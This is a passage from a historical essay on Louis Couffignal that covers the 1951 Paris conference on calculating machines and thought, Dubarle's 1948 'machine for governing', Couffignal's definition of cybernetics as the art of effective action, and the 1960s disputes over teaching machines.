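The conference of 8–13 January 1951, "Calculating machines and human thought", combined Couffignal's two interests. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for it. The published proceedings record 268 participants from eleven countries. Alwin Walther, a computing specialist from Darmstadt and the only German there, counted 259 names on the printed list, including 184 from France and 40 from Britain. The list includes women who worked as human computers at the Institut Blaise Pascal, and Mouyssinat counts ten women in all, although Brock infers from the invitation to the closing banquet that only men took part.

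The physicist Louis de Broglie presided over the first part, on new machines, where Howard Aiken presented his latest Harvard computers, Williams the work at Manchester, and Couffignal his pilot machine. The second part covered mathematical problems for large machines. Maurice Wilkes described what Cambridge had learned from using EDSAC since the summer of 1949, including its library of ready-made program sections. Lapicque presided over the third part, on "large machines, logic and the physiology of the nervous system", which was the reason for the conference's title.

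Several speakers in this last part had brought machines. Gonzalo Torres Quevedo showed an automatic chess player that his father Leonardo had built around 1920. It played a king and rook against a human opponent's king, following fixed rules that always won but did not always give the quickest mate. A lamp lit when the opponent made an illegal move, and the machine stopped playing after the third one.

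The British neurophysiologist William Grey Walter demonstrated his electric "tortoises", which steered towards a light, worked their way round obstacles, and could return to a power source when their batteries ran low. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, presented the homeostat, which was designed to keep four needles near their central positions. If a disturbance drove them too far out, the machine changed its settings, at random if necessary, until it found a set that brought them back.

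Ashby used the homeostat to argue against the comparison in the conference's title. In his abstract for CNRS's *Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine* (1951), he wrote that a calculating machine exists to obey orders while a brain exists to keep the body alive, so one should expect them to work differently. Lapicque attacked him as soon as he had finished, objecting that the homeostat was a very imperfect representation of the human brain. Others tried to calm the dispute by calling it a quarrel about words.

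The comparison had other critics. McCulloch complained about the title, remarking that brains are calculating machines but that the machines people had built were not yet brains. The Marseille neurologist Henri Gastaut held that the essential difference was that machines hardly ever make mistakes, whereas brains make them all the time and adapt through them. He thought computing machines could help psychologists think about thinking but could not do it themselves.

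### What Couffignal meant by a machine

During the discussions, the mathematician André Lichnerowicz complained that nobody had clearly defined a machine. He suggested that it might be a model, in space and time, of a mathematical structure. Couffignal offered a more practical definition. He said a machine is a set of material parts, inanimate or even living, whose purpose is to replace human beings in an operation they have defined in advance.

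This is the same approach he took in his mechanical analysis. The words "or even living" make the definition very broad, and it would seem to include an office of clerks doing calculations.

The phrase "defined in advance" matters more for the question of thought. After Couffignal's closing talk, a participant recalled his description of imagination as what is not defined in advance, and said that a machine therefore shows imagination when it meets conditions nobody foresaw. The Belgian engineer Georges Boulanger interrupted to ask whether a broken-down engine is showing imagination.

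Boulanger's joke exposes a gap in the definition, because unplanned behaviour is not necessarily imaginative. Ashby's homeostat is a harder case for Couffignal than a broken engine, because Ashby had defined its task in advance but not the settings it would find, and those settings worked. Couffignal's division between planned operations and imagination has no obvious place for a machine that finds its own way to a goal someone has given it. Another participant, Pottier, thought the homeostat's method could be extended to make a reasoning machine that learned by remembering which of its trials had succeeded.

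Boulanger also asked whether a machine could one day become conscious of itself and the world. A participant named Salet replied that the question had no scientific meaning. He said that a machine's intelligence only reflected its designer's, and that nobody could properly call machines intelligent until they invented and built other machines.

### The closing talk

Couffignal gave the last paper of the conference, on new analogies between calculating machines and the brain. According to his abstract in the CNRS papers, he began with memory. Calculating machines have a permanent memory and a temporary one, and work by sending short pulses through complicated circuits. He compared the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, to the transistor, then a recent invention, and inferred that synapses could form two-state switches that serve as permanent memory, while a passing electrical change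 in the surrounding tissue serves as temporary memory.

He then went much further, hoping to locate the rules of logic in the structure of nerve circuits, to explain some agnosias (disorders in which a person can no longer recognise things), and to derive a biological definition of consciousness from how the two memories work together. The abstract also deals with genius, paranoia and the sense of time.

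Very little of this follows from the analogy. A brain and a calculator both need to store things for long and short periods, but they may do so by different means, and the abstract does not propose an experiment to find out. By contrast, Grey Walter's abstract lists the separate operations that a simple kind of learning requires and mentions experiments to find the corresponding mechanisms in animal brains.

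The end of the talk was about improving human thought. Couffignal drew on work by Belin-Milleron, who held that people normally reason from a few fixed ideas characteristic of their civilisation. He proposed to compare this real logic with the ideal logic that machines carry out, and expected the comparison to increase the intellectual powers of individuals and of humanity. Brock sums up the aim as getting humans to think like computers, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had wanted machines that worked more like brains. Couffignal probably did hope for this, since he calls the machine's logic ideal, but the abstract presents the comparison first as a way of investigating the brain and does not explain how it would improve people's reasoning.

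### The first conference on artificial intelligence?

The computing historian Herbert Bruderer has argued that the Paris meeting could count as the first major conference on artificial intelligence, five years before the Dartmouth workshop in the United States, which usually has that title. Mouyssinat agrees. Speakers discussed topics that fit this description, including chess, learning, shape recognition and mechanical deduction. Uttley argued that a computing machine could do a limited kind of inductive reasoning by finding the properties that all the objects in a set share.

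Carpenter sees a missed opportunity. The people who understood stored programs and the people who wanted to explain thought were in the same building for six days, yet the proceedings record no discussion of Wilkes's talk, perhaps the most practical of the week. Most of the audience did not grasp that one computer could run any program, including one that imitated some part of human reasoning. Carpenter also blames language difficulties and the mixing of two subjects that were both at an early stage.

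Turing did not attend the Paris meeting. He had published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" only a few months before, and during 1950 he had met McCulloch, Uttley, Grey Walter and Ashby, who all spoke there. Carpenter suggests that he was busy with his new work on biological growth and was waiting for the Manchester computer. His absence might have mattered less if somebody else had presented his argument, but F. M. Colebrook of the National Physical Laboratory seems to have been the only speaker to mention him.

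Carpenter's verdict fits the record better. Speakers at the conference raised many of the questions that artificial intelligence researchers later took up, but they mostly answered them with special-purpose devices or analogies to nerves, and the conference did not start a research programme. Mounier-Kuhn (2025), in *Pour une histoire de l'intelligence artificielle en France*, places it in the cybernetic excitement that preceded French research on artificial intelligence. That research began in the 1960s, and one of its first topics was automatic theorem proving at the Institut Blaise Pascal, where Couffignal had by then lost his post. The conference had a more immediate effect on ordinary computing, since Carpenter reports Mounier-Kuhn's opinion that it helped numerical analysis gain a place in French universities.

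### "Les machines à penser"

In 1952 the Éditions de Minuit published Couffignal's 153-page book *Les machines à penser*. A German translation with a foreword by the philosopher Max Bense followed in 1955, and a second French edition in 1964, according to Monoskop. The title, "Thinking machines", makes sense if thinking includes logical deduction, and Couffignal had called logic the working method of the brain in his closing talk. It was still a bold title, because he had just defined a machine by operations that people lay down for it.

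In his Paris statements, Couffignal accepted that machines could have memory and deduction, but not imagination, which he described as something nobody can define beforehand. He was less clear about consciousness. He proposed that it depends on how a permanent and a temporary memory work together. A machine with both might then conceivably be conscious, but he did not draw that conclusion in his abstract.

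In *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique*, which Triclot dates to 1952, de Broglie credits Couffignal with showing that the new theories could help to explain logical thought. But de Broglie argues that calculating machines are fast and reliable because they are automatic, and that for the same reason they lack the urge to go beyond what is already known. In his view, they do only the work they were built for and are not aware that they exist.

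De Broglie and Couffignal agreed that a machine follows a plan, but they disagreed about how much of thought this leaves out. De Broglie held that a discovery has real value only because the discoverer is conscious of it, so even a perfect deduction by a machine would not be thought. Couffignal judged machines by the functions they performed, and by that test a machine that deduces correctly has done part of the work of thinking.

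### Dubarle's machine for governing

The best-known French warning about the new machines came before the conference, in Dominique Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics*. *Le Monde* printed it on 28 December 1948, less than ten weeks after the book appeared, under the title "Towards the machine for governing" (*machine à gouverner*). Dubarle was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*.

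He reasoned that machines already collected and processed information in order to reach decisions. A state that could gather enough data on production and markets, and predict how people would react on average, could use Wiener's statistics and John von Neumann's theory of games to calculate the likely results of each policy. It would become the best-informed player in every field and the only one able to coordinate them all. Everyone else would have to choose between "almost immediate ruin" and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need force.

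Dubarle said that such a machine might make up for the obvious failings of politicians, "for good or ill, who knows?", but he also imagined a world that any clear-sighted person would find worse than hell. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, finds his tone less alarmist than that of a similar warning from 2014. This passage is hardly less alarmist, though the article as a whole may be.

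Dubarle took some of his material from Couffignal. He listed five kinds of new machine, and Triclot traces two of them, for sorting documents and for running services such as postal cheques, to an article Couffignal had published that February. The other three, for reading to the blind, predicting flight paths and playing chess, came from Wiener. Triclot also argues that the governing machine was a large-scale version of Couffignal's calculator, because Couffignal had modelled the calculator's organisation on an office. This argument is less convincing, because Dubarle's state gets its power from prediction and strategy, which he took from Wiener and von Neumann, and it would be just as powerful with a computer of any other design.

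Couffignal's 1951 abstract ends with the hope that machines will help to make people more intelligent. Neither the abstract nor the passages that Triclot quotes from him warn about where office automation might lead. The conference ended with a joke by Grey Walter about "sorcerer's apprentices".

Dubarle soon became less alarmed. In September 1950 he wrote in the review *Esprit* that the means for a scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it. In the same issue the editor, Albert Béguin, returned to the earlier fear and warned of an inhuman society whose only joy would be to see everything working properly.

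## Cybernetics as the art of effective action, 1949–1966

Dubarle and Couffignal soon belonged to the same society, the Cercle d'études cybernétiques. Robert Vallée, a young graduate of the École Polytechnique, founded it with Wiener and de Broglie as patrons. According to Triclot, the members also included Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who had introduced game theory to France, and the science writers Pierre de Latil and Albert Ducrocq.

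Sources disagree about when the Cercle d'études cybernétiques began. Triclot and a profile of the founder, *Professor Robert Vallée*, give 1950. Johnson's *'French' Cybernetics* (2014) gives 1949, as does the title of a chapter in Ronan Le Roux's history of French cybernetics, *Le Cercle d'études cybernétiques (1949-1953)* (2018). The earlier date is probably right, since Le Roux has studied the group most closely. Johnson cites Le Roux's earlier work, so *'French' Cybernetics* is not independent evidence. The first lecture series took place in April and May 1950, which may be why people remember that year as the beginning. Fourteen more sessions followed between 1951 and 1953.

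In 1952 Couffignal wrote *L'organisation des recherches de sciences comparées* ("The organisation of research in comparative sciences"), which Le Roux reprints as an appendix to his history. The title recalls the "comparative anatomy" of his thesis and the analogies of his closing talk in 1951.

After 1953 French-speaking cyberneticians met mainly in Namur, Belgium. Couffignal founded the Association internationale de cybernétique with the engineer Georges Boulanger. Its first congress ran from 26 to 29 June 1956, and the proceedings, *1er Congrès international de cybernétique* (1958), fill 924 pages. Triclot points out that interest in cybernetics had already been declining for several years in the United States. Couffignal was about to lose his post at the CNRS, and the association gave him a position in the field that did not depend on his calculator.

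### A definition without machines

At Namur Couffignal gave a paper, "Essai d'une définition générale de la cybernétique" ("Attempt at a general definition of cybernetics"). In *La Cybernétique* (1963) he restated his definition of cybernetics as "l'art de rendre efficace l'action", the art of making action effective. An action is *efficace* if it achieves its aim. English versions often use "efficiency", as in McGill University's *Tool Module*, a teaching page that still opens with Couffignal's definition. That word is slightly misleading, because a process can be fast and cheap and still miss its aim.

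In Wiener's pairing of control and communication, control is mainly negative feedback, according to Vallée's *History of Cybernetics*. A device compares the actual value of some quantity with the desired value, and the gap between them triggers a correction that reduces it. A simple heating system might follow the rule

correction = k × (desired temperature − actual temperature),

where k is a number that the designer chooses. Suppose the room is at 16 degrees and should be at 20. If k is 0.5, the first correction adds 2 degrees, the next adds 1, and the room goes through 18, 19 and 19.5 towards its target. If k is 2.5, the first correction adds 10 degrees and takes the room to 26. The second subtracts 15 and takes it to 11, and the swings keep growing. The same arithmetic holds for an engine's speed or a ship's course, if the correction follows the same rule.

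Communication matters because information about the gap has to reach the part that makes the correction, and noise can distort the signal on the way. The American engineer Claude Shannon measured the information in a message by how unexpected it is, regardless of its meaning. A message that an event of probability p has occurred carries −log₂ p bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question therefore carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and a message identifying one of eight equally likely outcomes carries three.

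Couffignal defined cybernetics by its result, effective action, whereas Wiener defined it by the mechanisms it studies. A good thermostat fits both definitions. A badly adjusted one that makes the room swing between hot and cold is still a subject for Wiener's theory, but under Couffignal's definition it is simply a failure. A carpenter who picks a heavier hammer meets Couffignal's definition by making an action more effective, without any theory of feedback or signals.

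Couffignal's phrase "effective action" also avoided a translation problem, though there is no evidence that he chose it for this reason. Johnson explains that the English "control" has no single French equivalent, because *contrôle* usually means checking something after it has happened. Early French writers on cybernetics therefore used several words to cover the idea: *commande* (an order that comes before the act), *asservissement* (the subordination of one part of a machine to another) and *régulation*.

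Calling cybernetics an art also had a long history. Plato had used the Greek word for the art of the ship's pilot, and in 1834 the physicist André-Marie Ampère had used *cybernétique* for the science of government. Triclot thinks this etymology helped turn French cybernetics towards action and management. He describes the American original as essentially a physics of signals, and the French version as an elder sister of operational research, the mathematical study of how best to run operations such as transport or managing stocks. He cites Couffignal's definition as an example of the change.

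### The computing office as an example

Couffignal had described his calculator in similar terms before he defined cybernetics. He wrote that the machine would replace a computing office, so arranging its parts was partly a scientific and technical problem, but above all one of "scientific organisation of work". Guilbaud quoted this passage in 1954, and Triclot quotes it from Guilbaud.

This approach might apply as follows to the postal cheque accounts that Couffignal hoped to automate. The aim is a correct balance for every account at the end of the day. The information consists of the incoming slips, the previous balances, and the figures passed between desks. Some decisions come up with every slip, such as whether a withdrawal is larger than the balance, which requires the comparison function described in his thesis. Execution is the adding and subtracting. Either a clerk or a machine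 can do each of these jobs, and on Couffignal's definition it makes no difference which, provided the balances are correct.

This way of thinking had a sensible side, because an engineer who needs a rough answer today gains nothing by waiting a month for a precise one. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Couffignal always saw a computing centre as a place for making tables, charts and nomograms for quick approximate work, which he called "useful calculations".

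But according to the same profile, he always believed that the real problem was how to connect classical machines, and never understood how completely electronic speed had changed it. The example of the office may have encouraged this mistake, since somebody who starts from the way clerks divide up a calculation will tend to keep their division of labour even when a fast machine no longer needs it. Couffignal's definition allows a complete redesign but does not prompt one.

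### The inspector and the teaching machine

Teaching was the human activity Couffignal knew best. He had taught for years and had long been an inspector general. According to the IEEE Computer Society profile, he was appointed to the technical education inspectorate during the war, apparently before the autumn of 1944. Other accounts give 1945 and refer to public education in general. These may be two appointments, or one described loosely. The wartime date is better supported for technical education, because the profile is based on Ramunni's research.

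Some biographies also credit him with creating the first BTS (*brevet de technicien supérieur*), the French higher technician's certificate. The profile, which lists his offices in some detail, does not mention it. As an inspector general, he could well have helped design the courses and examinations, but only the ministry could create a state diploma. Any claim that he did more than help with the design needs better evidence.

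By the spring of 1963 he was president of an association for cybernetic pedagogy and editor of its bulletin. In the first issue, he defined pedagogy as an action of one human being on another that aims to transmit information and fix it in the memory. Since cybernetics was the art of making action effective, it included teaching.

He then asked in which subjects a mechanical device could replace the teacher, and answered that it could in all those based on "mental mechanisms", including mathematics and the natural sciences. He also included practice in combining pieces of knowledge, "which is often called the spirit of invention". In 1951 he had described imagination as something nobody can define in advance. The two positions are compatible if the machine only sets the exercises and the pupil does the inventing, but he had clearly come to think that at least some invention could be learned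 through drill.

Gilbert Walusinski, the secretary general of the French association of mathematics teachers, attacked the article in the association's bulletin for May and June 1963, in a reply titled "A new teaching machine: the windmill". Barbazo (2010) reprints the text in *La formation continue en construction*. Walusinski stressed that Couffignal had written "replaced" and not "helped". Couffignal had cited American experiments in which classes taught by machine did better on average at the end of the year than classes taught in the usual way. Walusinski remarked that Couffignal gave few details, which is a fair complaint, because an average means little to a reader who does not know what the pupils studied, how they were chosen or what the final test measured.

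In *De la télépédagogie à la pédagogie cybernétique*, the school reformer Célestin Freinet, who led the Modern School movement, called the definition itself dangerous, because if it were accurate it would justify replacing teachers with machines. He thought teaching also worked through silent example and the influence of reason and feeling. He disputed the bulletin's statement that children learn their mother tongue by mechanical repetition, and held that they learn it by trial and error. He argued that people forget much of what they learn by rote, while a single event that moves them can stay with them for life.

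Freinet also objected to the bulletin's description of teaching as a transmission of information "in the sense of information theory", whose object was a set of measurable signs. His objection was strong, because Shannon's measure leaves out meaning, a restriction that Vallée remarks people have not always respected. If a pupil is equally likely to answer "true" or "false", the answer carries one bit, whether the question is about a spelling rule or the causes of a war. Engineers can use the measure to calculate how much capacity a television channel needs to carry a lesson, but not to find out whether anybody has understood it.

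Some people feared that standardised teaching would take away their freedom. The bulletin dismissed these fears as commonplaces and attributed them, where they were sincere, to "collective auto-suggestion". Freinet thought this far too flippant.

Couffignal argued his case more carefully in an article for the review *L'Éducation nationale*, which Freinet discussed late in 1963 in *La parole du maitre et le livre*. He wrote that since the invention of printing, schools had had only two instruments, the teacher's voice and the book. Where a pupil merely listened and then studied a text, he argued, television, film, or even a phonograph with a slide projector could replace the teacher without harm. To him, the good results of correspondence courses suggested that the book alone might be enough. Teachers would then be free to guide the development of "the intelligence and the heart", where machines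 did not seem able to replace them "for the moment". This position is more modest than the one in the bulletin, though it is not clear whether he was replying to his critics.

Freinet called this conclusion perfectly logical. He agreed that most teachers already worked like robots, and he was making programmed strips of his own for pupils to work through. He wanted to mechanise much less than Couffignal did, mainly arithmetic, for which he planned a hundred strips. But he also described a scheme in Oran in which 50 or 60 pupils would work with strips or television in a common room while the other teachers took groups of 15 to 18. This is close to Couffignal's division of labour, though the two men disagreed about how much of learning is routine.

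Wiener's narrower idea would have helped here, because it distinguishes between two devices that Couffignal offered for the same purpose. A film runs the same way whether or not the pupils follow it. Couffignal also discussed programmed teaching, in which short texts alternate with questions that check whether the pupil has understood them. If the answer determines which text comes next, the lesson has feedback and can correct itself. Couffignal's definition distinguishes the two only by how effective they are.

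### Is the definition too broad?

Couffignal's definition seems to include most of what people do on purpose, since they try to make cooking, surgery and warfare effective too. A science also needs results that carry over from one case to another. The feedback rule has such results, since it predicts that the heating will settle down for one value of k and swing out of control for another. Knowing that a lesson and a postal account both have aims does not help anyone improve either.

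Couffignal could have answered that he had called cybernetics an art, and that an art does not need a law of its own. Medicine, for example, draws on several sciences and is unified by its purpose. Another defence is that cybernetics does not need a single definition. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Definitions of Cybernetics* suggests that the subject could have several without contradicting itself.

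Neither defence solves the practical problem that the definition does not distinguish cybernetics from operational research, management or engineering. One could narrow it to actions that adjust themselves on the way to a goal, but that brings back Wiener's concept of feedback. The definition works better as a description of Couffignal's practice since his thesis of asking what a task is for and then which person or part should do each piece of it. At least one librarian seems to have found the subject hard to classify, since the French defence ministry's library catalogue files the 1963 edition of *La Cybernétique* under miscellaneous works on "political and domestic economy", a heading that also includes agriculture and finance.

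### Readers in France and Germany

French authors had a large audience for such books because Wiener's *Cybernetics* did not appear in French until 2014, although a translation of his more popular second book came out in 1952. Latil in 1953 and Ducrocq in 1955 both cited Couffignal for his work on binary calculation before and after the war. Johnson sees these citations as part of an effort to give an American science French ancestors, among them Pascal and Descartes. The credit was generous, given Valtat's earlier patents, and slightly odd coming from Latil, who held that calculating machines did not strictly belong to cybernetics. Both books predate the Namur congress, so they are not evidence of what Latil and Ducrocq thought of Couffignal's definition.

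German readers knew Couffignal through *Denkmaschinen*, Elisabeth Walther and Bense's translation of *Les machines à penser*. According to Monoskop, it came out again in 1965.

*La Cybernétique* probably reached more people. It was a 128-page paperback in the popular series *Que sais-je?* and cost 2.50 francs. The series already had a 1954 book by Guilbaud with the same title, so the publisher numbered Couffignal's 638 bis. The third edition (1968) and the fourth (1972) are numbered 638, so his book had apparently replaced Guilbaud's in the series. Couffignal died on 4 July 1966, aged 64, before either edition appeared.
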